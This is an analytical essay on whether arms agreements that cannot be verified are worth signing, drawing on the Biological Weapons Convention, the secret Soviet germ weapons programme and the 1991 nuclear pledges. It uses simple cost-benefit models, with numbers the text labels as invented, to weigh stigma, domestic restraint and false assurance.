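# Whether arms agreements that cannot be verified are still worth making for cyber operations and AI

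## What makes an agreement unverifiable, and the case for and against signing one

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit weapons or how armies use them. Most scholars follow the 1961 definition by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which includes every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, including both treaties and looser political or military arrangements.

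Many arms control agreements have no inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the regulated weapons have no oversight. Some of those weapons are easy to watch from a distance. An agreement on the rest is unverifiable, meaning that the other parties, with the means they have, might not detect a breach for years.

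The best-known unverifiable arms agreement is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and negotiations to add a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Governments have since made promises about hacking and artificial intelligence that are also hard to check. Supporters believe such pledges build norms, or shared expectations of how states should behave, which can hold without a treaty or an inspector. Critics believe they constrain honest states and encourage the rest to cheat secretly.

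### What counts as verification

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. A panel of 16 government experts, with members from the United States, Russia and China, used almost the same words in a report that appears in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008).

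Verification can use satellites, seismometers and spies as well as inspections, so long as they let the parties judge one another's conduct. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties of the 1970s. Those agreements could be verified without inspectors because missile silos are large and don't move. Confidence-building measures, which are voluntary or politically agreed exchanges of information meant to reduce suspicion, usually fall short of verification because a state can leave out what it wants to hide.

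Verification can work without being perfect. As UNIDIR and VERTIC explain, would-be violators can never be certain of escaping notice, and some doubt is enough to deter many of them. But the other parties have to discover a violation early enough to respond, and verification will not deter a government that does not mind being exposed.

Technical analysis alone cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also had other disputes, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed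 later that year did not cover underground tests.

A violator can hide a breach of a possession ban in an ordinary-looking building, but a breach of a use ban is usually visible. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. McCauley and Payne recount in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* that it did not ban research or stockpiling, and that its signatories insisted on a right to retaliate in kind. It therefore allowed the germ weapons programmes that France ran from 1921 to 1940, Japan started in 1929 and the Soviet Union started in the 1930s.

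Even a ban on use can be hard to police, because a deliberate disease outbreak may look natural. The damage from a cyber operation may be obvious while the attacker remains unknown, so a ban on use in cyberspace depends on attribution, which means establishing and stating who carried out the operation.

The other distinction is between treaties, which are legally binding, and political commitments, which are public promises by governments without legal force. Lamberth and Scharre find that this makes little difference to whether an agreement succeeds. States used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty against it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits exports of certain missiles, has had some success, and the superpowers had no formal agreement on neutron bombs but still held back from deploying them. Legal form also has no bearing on whether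 anyone can verify compliance.

### Why some weapons defeat inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments that distrust each other seldom allow inspections because an inspector who comes to look for one thing also sees others. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also reveal how best to attack it. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can prove its honesty by opening its territory.

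Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement with inspections needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. The trade-off also shaped diplomacy between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The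 great powers' most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

The trade-off is harshest where permitted and forbidden work look alike. Daley illustrates this with a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo has few civilian lookalikes, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more when the technology is widely used in legitimate industry. Both problems apply to biological weapons and to most software.

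When inspection is out of reach, an agreement has to rest on what each side can find out for itself. Coe and Vaynman derive the condition under which such a "closed deal" can hold. In their model one state could arm in secret while another watches from outside, and the deal is viable only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

Here $k$ is the cost of trying to build the weapon, $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, so it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. $W$ is what the arming state could expect from conflict once it had the weapon, $V$ is what it would have left after the deal broke down, and $\delta$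 discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, and the right side is the net gain from cheating.

The deal is harder to sustain when something lowers $\tau$, such as civilian lookalikes, when a state can build the weapon quickly, or when the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman conclude that warships should be easier to limit this way than cyber weapons of similar impact. They also find that a proficient nuclear state needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a limit of zero, because cheating from zero changes the balance of power more.

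In one respect the model is generous to closed deals. It assumes that a completed weapon becomes known at once. A stock of pathogens or a library of software exploits can stay secret after completion, and its owner can go on collecting the rewards of good behaviour. (A weapon that nobody knows about buys no leverage in a negotiation, though, which takes away part of the temptation.)

### How much checking agreements provide

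Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, have tried to put numbers on this. Working from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at a two-day research event in April 2026, they scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The number of checking mechanisms and the depth of access count most heavily. Next come whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national intelligence count for less. Some of the results:

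| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
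| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons tend to have stronger verification. The average gap between high-risk and low-risk treaties is 13.97 points, but the BWC shows that the relationship is loose. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand access and equal ability to insist on it, while treaties among many states had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

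The scores depend on the chosen weights, and they measure checking, not compliance. New START has the second-highest score in the table, yet Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, records that Russia violated and then suspended it. The Antarctic and Seabed treaties score near the bottom, yet Lamberth and Scharre include their subjects among the successful pre-emptive bans. States demand inspection where the temptation to cheat is strong, and few governments wanted to put warheads on the ocean floor, so these cases don't show that inspection does no good.

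### The case for signing anyway

The UN panel of government experts recommended that states write agreements that can be verified effectively. It also accepted that some violations, particularly those involving dual-use goods, may go undetected or unproven. Where states cannot verify an agreement with confidence, the panel wrote, they may consider going ahead "using other appropriate means". Its recommendation did not list those means, but defenders of unverifiable agreements have several in mind.

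Stigma is the most familiar restraint on states when compliance cannot be verified. The disgrace attached to a weapon or practice makes states deny it and makes exposure more damaging. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, in part because a flat prohibition is easier to stigmatise. This is in tension with Coe and Vaynman's result on warheads, because a limit of zero is the clearest moral line but also needs the closest monitoring.

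A pledge can also work inside the country that makes it. If a government writes the promise into national law, its officials and scientists gain legal grounds to refuse orders that break it, and the government has to hide any secret programme from them or from the courts. Some officials or scientists may still reveal the programme. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes among the verification methods they propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but caution that success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

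A small calculation shows how much these internal costs can matter. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a rival cheats if

$$G > pC + n$$

where $G$ is its gain from cheating, $p$ is the chance that others catch it, $C$ is the cost it then pays, and $n$ is the cost it bears even if no other state ever finds out, through its own law or staff who refuse. Let $G$ be 10, $p$ be 0.05 and $C$ be 60. The expected punishment is 0.05 × 60, or 3. With $n$ at 0 the rival compares a gain of 10 with a cost of 3, and it cheats. With $n$ at 8 the cost rises to 11, and it complies, although its chance of exposure is still only one in twenty.

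To get the same result from detection alone, $p$ would have to rise above one in six. This may be impossible for a weapon that defeats inspection, so the argument for unverifiable pledges relies heavily on $n$. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, $n$ would be added to $k$, increasing what a state loses by trying. The argument's weak point is that the size of $n$ depends on the rival's courts, press and laboratories, which the other signatories can do little to influence.

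Vaynman argues that written rules help states set the limits of their cooperation and identify a partner that reneges. When evidence of a violation surfaces, perhaps through a defector, the accusers can cite a standard that the accused government accepted, instead of only objecting to conduct it never promised to avoid.

Mutual restraint has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence is mostly about using weapons, not possessing them. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that compliance depended mainly on reciprocity. Treaties helped opponents coordinate on what to avoid, and a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent's breach, because their domestic institutions made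 the commitment harder to abandon. Reciprocity can enforce a ban on bombing cities because everyone can see when it is broken. It is much less effective at enforcing a ban on possession, because the side that complies does not know when the other has cheated.

### The case against

Dodge, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, bluntly objects that the restraint is one-sided. Democracies, Dodge argues, keep agreements to the letter and often hold back from programmes that would violate only their "spirit". Authoritarian rivals ignore the terms when these become inconvenient, while using the treaty to constrain the democracies. In the calculation above, this would make $n$ high in Washington and close to zero in Moscow or Beijing.

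Many of Dodge's examples, however, are violations that became known, such as Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, Japan's building beyond the limits of the Washington naval agreements and Russia's conduct under New START. Dodge's best-documented point is that violators were rarely punished much, because leaders who had staked their reputations on an agreement were slow to admit it had failed. This problem concerns $C$ and applies to verified agreements too, but it still weakens the case for unverified ones. If the rival in the example expects a penalty of 20 on exposure instead of 60, the expected punishment falls from 3 to 1, and the rival cheats even with $n$ at 8.

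False assurance is a danger more specific to agreements that nobody can check. A government that trusts a promise the other side is not keeping may fail to prepare for a threat it would otherwise have matched. Vaynman, who does not oppose arms control, accepts that an agreement too weak to detect cheating may leave a state worse off than no agreement.

An agreement may also help a violator hide its cheating. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may use a verification system to claim a "clean bill of health", so a weak inspection can be worse than admitting that nobody has inspected. McCauley and Payne see a related danger in a taboo on using germ weapons that comes without effective limits on the ability to make them. Such a taboo leaves suspicious capabilities in place and makes everyone dread them, so a frightened neighbour may strike first.

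An open breach does a different kind of harm because it can discredit the norm for everyone. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply. Hitler then launched the Blitz, and neither side returned to its earlier restraint.

Another objection is that such agreements may succeed only where they are not needed. Dodge cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. Lamberth and Scharre are far more hopeful, but they agree that it works most often for weapons of modest military value. If everyone keeps a ban, the reason may therefore be that $G$ was already small, which makes it hard to credit the pledge for the restraint that follows.

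A second illustration, again with invented numbers, sets these gains and losses against each other from the signer's side. Let the value of signing be

$$V = (q_0 - q_1)H - q_1 a - f$$

$V$ here is unrelated to the $V$ in Coe and Vaynman's condition. $q_0$ is the chance that the rival builds the weapon without the pledge, and $q_1$ is the chance that it does so with the pledge. $H$ is the harm if it does, $a$ is the extra harm from a lowered guard, and $f$ is what the signer gives up by keeping its own promise. If the pledge cuts the rival's chance of building the weapon from 0.8 to 0.5, and $H$ is 100, $a$ is 20 and $f$ is 5, then the reduced danger adds 30, false assurance subtracts 10 and the signer's own sacrifice subtracts 5, so signing is worth +15. If $a$ were 60 and everything else stayed the same, false assurance would subtract 30 and signing would be worth −5.

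In the first version, the rival has an even chance of cheating, and the pledge is still worth having. In the second, the rival behaves the same way, but the signer loses because of its own complacency. If it kept its defences fully intact, with $a$ at 0, it would come out at +25. But if the pledge does not change the rival's behaviour at all, the first term vanishes and the signer loses at least $f$, even with its defences intact.

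The hardest number to estimate is $q_0 - q_1$, because nobody observes what the rival would have done without the promise. The signer has more control over $a$. UNIDIR and VERTIC advise states to keep other means of defence in case deterrence fails, and Dodge wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations, with a concrete response to each, before an agreement takes effect. Dodge doubts that democracies will keep this up, because no elected government likes to tell voters that they became less safe while it was in office.

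## A ban on germ weapons without inspections, and the secret Soviet programme (1969 to 1992)

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of germ weapons, so states that had reserved the right to retaliate had a reason to keep a stock. In February 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, said in a speech that his country still adhered to the Protocol but was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteria against an enemy who used them first. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought the speech a gross indiscretion. No treaty forbade the Soviet programme, but stigma was already leading the government to hide it, because it wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states owned such weapons.

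Thirty years later both superpowers had germ weapons, and the United States had not even joined the Protocol.

### Why governments accepted a ban they could not check

The United States moved first, and Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, trace the change partly to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who toured the US Army's germ weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in the early 1960s. Meselson asked why the country made anthrax, and the guide answered that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained nothing by showing poorer states how to kill on the same scale. His reports later reached President Richard Nixon through Henry Kissinger, Meselson's former Harvard colleague.

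On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, but continued its research on defences.

The official explanation was that germ weapons are unpredictable, hard to control and of little use in war. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, finds that American officials were also motivated by concern that such destructive and easily obtained weapons might spread widely. Both reasons make sense for a country that, like the United States, could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons and did not need a cheap substitute for them, even though a weapon useless to everyone would not spread.

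Nixon did not make the decision conditional on Moscow's actions. This made the later treaty easy for Washington to accept, because the treaty required the United States to give up only what it was already destroying. In the signer's calculation from the previous section, $f$, which is what a signer gives up by keeping its own promise, was close to zero.

Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, but armies valued chemical weapons more and were less willing to give them up. The British draft of July 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then reversed its position. It negotiated the final language with the United States, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons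 Program of the Soviet Union*. The final text dropped the Secretary-General's role.

American officials did not expect Moscow to allow inspectors on its soil to check for chemical or biological weapons. James Leonard, the chief US negotiator, called the resulting treaty a "gentleman's agreement". According to Cross and Klotz, the treaty's framers considered whether it needed a way to enforce compliance and decided that a clear rule was worth having without one.

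Inspections would have been difficult even with Soviet consent. Civilian facilities can look like weapons facilities, and Koblentz points out that defensive programmes use virtually identical equipment to offensive ones.

### What the treaty offers in place of inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its central provision, Article I, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The article does not list specific forbidden germs.

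The treaty therefore judges an activity by its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but not to put it in a bomb. This wording covers even organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972, but it also makes violations hard to prove. Roberts (2003), an American sceptic of inspections in this field, argues in *Arms Control without Arms Control* that proof is virtually impossible without finding an actual weapon or compelling evidence of intent. Koblentz adds that the treaty does not ban research or define which activities count as protective or peaceful.

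Article II gave members nine months to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. They did not have to declare what they had held or show anyone that it was gone.

The rest of the system depends on governments policing themselves and one another. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent violations on its territory, which in most countries means passing a law. Article V commits members to consult and cooperate when a problem arises. If that fails, Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and obliges members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation. It was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined.

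### The Soviet programme

Soviet work on germ weapons began long before the treaty, and Zilinskas dates it to a secret decree of 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. The generals gave priority to nuclear weapons, and the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics for a generation. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later said that the military command had considered closing it.

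Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov revived the Soviet programme. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West and that a military programme was the quickest way to get money for it. He reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, although Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. Smirnov, who had directed the military programme since the 1950s, argued for its revival in the General Staff. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering.

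A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but reported to the military. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning germ weapons the following April. Its programme to develop them then had a higher classification than its nuclear programme, because it was about to become illegal.

The Soviet programme became the largest in the world. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about 50 centres, some of which also did other work, and judges the programme's capabilities far beyond those of any other known programme. The breach lasted more than 15 years according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, and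 more than 20 according to Zilinskas. The difference depends partly on whether the count starts with the decision to expand the programme, the treaty's signature in 1972 or its entry into force in 1975.

These accounts rest mainly on interviews with former participants. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg spent more than a decade on their history of the programme, but the Soviet documents from the period remain classified. Most of their witnesses came from Biopreparat, whose staff were not cleared to know why the leadership made its decisions. The evidence about facilities and research is therefore much stronger than the evidence about motives.

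An accident gave the world its best chance to discover the programme. In early April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, removed hospital records. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation, and Soviet officials again blamed tainted meat.

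In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the story in the United States in considerable medical detail, and Meselson, by then a leading authority on germ weapons, found it plausible. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team identified at least 66 deaths and showed that most victims had been in a narrow band running downwind from the military compound. The outbreak had remained in dispute for over a decade, even though it happened in a city of more than a million people. The treaty allowed Washington to ask about the outbreak but did not give it the right to inspect the site.

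Defectors exposed the secret programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. Koblentz reports that his information led British and American intelligence to double their estimates of the number of Soviet germ warfare facilities. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992.

On 14 May 1990 Britain and the United States privately confronted Moscow about the programme. That month Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret decree ordering Biopreparat to halt its weapons work. But Yury Kalinin, the general who ran Biopreparat, inserted a loophole that allowed funding to continue, then withheld the decree from the institutes' directors. The decree mostly helped Biopreparat hide its work from civilian officials in the Kremlin.

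In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and ordered the work to stop. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its facilities, but Zilinskas writes that the military institutes stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. Nobody outside Russia has been able to establish how much of the programme Yeltsin's order ended.

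### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. It built its germ weapons in the 1980s, when, as a signatory, it was obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose but was not yet a full member. Koblentz cites an American intelligence estimate that the programme cost $100 million to $200 million, and says that Iraq went from research to production in five years. Before the Gulf War, the United States immunised some of its troops against Iraq's main agents but did not identify Iraq's largest production plant.

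Iraq gained little deterrence from these weapons. During the war it kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, to be launched if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad. Israel and the United States learned of this only in 1995, so the threat could not have deterred them during the war.

South Africa ratified the treaty in 1975 and probably didn't intend to cheat at first. A government chemist, Jean de Villiers, advised in the 1970s that germ weapons would work poorly in the country's strong sunlight and offered it no advantage. The security forces became more interested after the Soweto uprising of 1976, and in 1981 the government started Project Coast, a chemical and biological programme that supplied covert units with agents for assassinations. The programme ended in 1993. Cross and Klotz say British and American pressure led the next government to acknowledge it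 in documents submitted to the treaty's members.

### Would inspections have stopped Moscow?

The timing suggests that the lack of inspections did not cause the Soviet breach. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for four decades before it signed the treaty, and it decided to expand that work while the treaty was still under discussion or earlier. Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision. Five would have been present without a treaty: the existing programme, a civilian industry that could hide a larger one, ambitious scientists, the military's desire for Western technology, and the balance of power with the United States and China.

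The sixth factor was that Moscow could probably keep the work secret. Inspections might have changed that, but the Soviet government would not admit inspectors. The realistic alternative to an unverifiable agreement in 1972 was therefore no agreement, and the Soviet programme would very likely have gone ahead anyway. The pledge barely changed the chance that Moscow would build the weapons, so $q_0 - q_1$ in the earlier calculation was close to zero.

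American disarmament may have made cheating more attractive. Koblentz notes that Soviet efforts expanded after both the Geneva Protocol and the 1972 treaty, and suggests that the agreements may have partly inspired the expansion. A secret weapon is more useful against an enemy who has stopped preparing for it, and Zilinskas thinks surprise was central to the military case. But the United States had already disarmed on its own, so if an American promise tempted Moscow, it was more likely Nixon's in 1969 than the treaty.

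The lack of verification may have done more harm by leaving the Soviets unsure about the Americans than by leaving the Americans unsure about the Soviets. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that historians concluded Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. Raymond Garthoff, a former US intelligence analyst, has argued that the FBI encouraged such beliefs by feeding Moscow false information through double agents.

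Better verification would have weakened the hawks' case in Moscow, though perhaps not by much. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former germ warfare buildings that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and later complained that the visit was superficial. Advocates of the Soviet programme could also argue that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of Fort Detrick could disprove. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth, in Zilinskas's view, but they had little reason to pass it on to officials whose budgets depended on an American threat.

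The Soviet Union's promise also failed almost completely to restrain its government from within. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were running an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union had to match it, which gave anyone with doubts a patriotic reason to carry on. No independent court or newspaper could take up a complaint. The first senior insider defected 17 years after the treaty was signed.

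The United States had a much smaller failure. Helped by extreme secrecy within the agency, CIA scientists kept a stock of toxins that Nixon's order required them to destroy. A congressional investigation exposed them in 1975. This roughly illustrates a high $n$, the penalty a government faces at home for breaking its word. In Moscow, by contrast, Kalinin defied a direct order from the head of state and kept his programme running.

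### Western intelligence and defences

When Nixon renounced germ weapons, he assured the public that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. But a 1970 US government report, which Koblentz quotes, described useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling as "nonexistent". The treaty was not signed until two years later, so false assurance from it cannot explain why the West knew so little at the start.

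Intelligence agencies had done no better when possession was legal. During the Second World War the Allies greatly underestimated Japan's germ warfare programme and greatly overestimated Germany's, which barely existed because Hitler had forbidden it. Germ weapons programmes are hard to spy on with or without a treaty. A ban makes this harder by giving a violator a stronger reason for secrecy, as the Soviet programme's exceptional classification shows.

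The treaty also did not make the United States trust the Soviet Union for long. Washington challenged Moscow over the Sverdlovsk outbreak within a year, and in 1984 and 1985 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress formal reports accusing the Soviet Union of violating arms agreements, including this one.

The argument that the treaty gave false assurance is stronger on defence. Koblentz argues that governments find it hard to fund protection against a threat they cannot demonstrate, and that most vaccines and detectors work only against agents the defender already knows about. The West did not know what Biopreparat was making, so it could not prepare properly. The problem was made worse by the belief that germ weapons had no military use, which Koblentz traces to the American renunciation in 1969 and the ratification of the treaty in 1975. Nixon's public justification became conventional wisdom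 and discouraged people from asking why a government with different needs might want the weapons.

It is hard to say how much of this complacency came from the treaty. The idea that the weapons were useless preceded it and helped persuade governments to sign. With Nixon's renunciation but no treaty, governments might have been almost as badly prepared. NATO's nuclear weapons also limited the damage from misplaced trust, at least against an open attack, because Moscow could not have used its germ weapons without risking a much larger war.

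### The critics who wanted to give up on the treaty

By the early 1980s some Americans thought the treaty was worse than useless. Robert Bartley and William Kucewicz of the *Wall Street Journal* argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that Soviet violations cast doubt on the future of arms agreements in general. In August 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told a congressional committee that the treaty was "critically deficient and unfixable". Part of his reasoning was that advances in biotechnology were making it easier to produce new agents quickly and in small facilities, so no inspections could keep up.

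The critics relied on two main charges, and only one has been confirmed. The first was that the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from a weapons plant, which was true, though the Reagan administration could not prove it at the time. The second was that the Soviet Union and its allies had sprayed toxins known as "yellow rain" on villagers in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings. Elisa Harris, an arms control specialist, questioned the evidence for both charges in 1987, and most scientists now share her doubts about yellow rain.

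Others defended the treaty by asking how much verification it needed. In American practice, verification was "adequate" if the United States could detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard, which it called "effective". In *Verifying the Unverifiable* (1990), Chevrier argued that the treaty met the "adequate" standard, although other countries had more reason to worry than the United States did. Chevrier also proposed strengthening the treaty with fuller reporting, better ways to settle accusations, and laboratory inspections.

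The "adequate" standard depends heavily on what counts as significant. By 1990 British intelligence had Pasechnik's account of a vast programme whose size the West had not grasped for almost two decades. Chevrier's judgement can still hold only if the Soviet weapons would have made little difference in a war between nuclear powers. That may be true, but it is a claim about nuclear deterrence more than about the treaty's ability to detect violations.

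Feith was right that the treaty could not detect a determined violator, but that does not mean the United States would have been better off without it. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could accuse Moscow of breaking a promise it had made to them. Without the treaty, they could only have objected to a weapons programme that the Soviet Union was free to make as large as it liked. The accusation produced a confession only after Yeltsin came to power. But when he ordered the programme to stop, he recommitted Russia to the treaty and never argued that Russia was entitled to the weapons.

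That response is some evidence that the norm survived the breach. Roberts, who thinks verification futile, still considers the prohibition strong, because no country admits to developing or possessing germ weapons. Even Putin's reversal suggests a stigma, since a government that felt none would not have needed to deny what Yeltsin had confessed. But denial is a low standard, because it shows that governments are ashamed to possess the weapons openly, as Voroshilov's superiors already were in 1938, and is little guide to what they keep in secret.

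Koblentz is more pessimistic, noting that the number of states suspected of developing germ weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by the early 2000s, and that most of them had joined the treaty. But these figures count suspicions based on poor intelligence. For example, the US government's 2002 list of violators included Iraq, which had by then abandoned its programme. Cross and Klotz cite a survey by the researcher Seth Carus that found 15 known national programmes between 1915 and 2015, and eight probable or possible ones. Most of the known programmes were small and lasted only a few years.

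Cross and Klotz think low military value explains much of this restraint, because a weapon with no practical use is easy to renounce. South Africa's history supports their view. It joined the treaty when its experts saw no use for germ weapons and cheated once its security forces had found a use for them. The norm survived the Soviet breach, but it did not stop governments that badly wanted the weapons. Members responded to the revelations by trying to add inspections to the treaty, but the talks failed in 2001.

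### The nuclear promises of 1991

While Kalinin was evading Gorbachev's decree, Gorbachev made another promise that nobody could verify, and it turned out much better. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar pledges and others, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

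These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political commitments, with no inspections and no exchange of data on how many warheads each side had. They were also quicker to make than a treaty. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, whereas the two governments had taken nine years to negotiate START I, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that they had signed that July.

The United States finished its withdrawals in mid-1992 and dismantled the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. By May 1992 Russia had brought back the tactical warheads stationed in the other former Soviet republics. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000, while recent estimates for Russia are between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lowest starting figure and the highest final one imply a cut of more than 80 percent, although some of it would probably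 have happened anyway as old warheads wore out.

Those estimates are wide because the initiatives included no verification, so nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads it started with or how many it destroyed. Russia said in 2000 that it had nearly finished, except for its ground forces' warheads, and it blamed that delay on a shortage of money. When American officials complained in 2004, Russia answered that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The US State Department has since concluded that Russia is not keeping all of them, and Russia now fields the Iskander, a short-range ground-launched missile that can carry a nuclear warhead.

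These promises achieved much more than the Soviet signature of 1972, mainly because both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons. The failed coup of August 1991 had shown that the Soviet state was breaking up, and thousands of its small, portable warheads were scattered across republics that might soon be foreign countries. American nuclear shells in Germany had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved. The gain from cheating, $G$, was therefore small or even negative for both sides.

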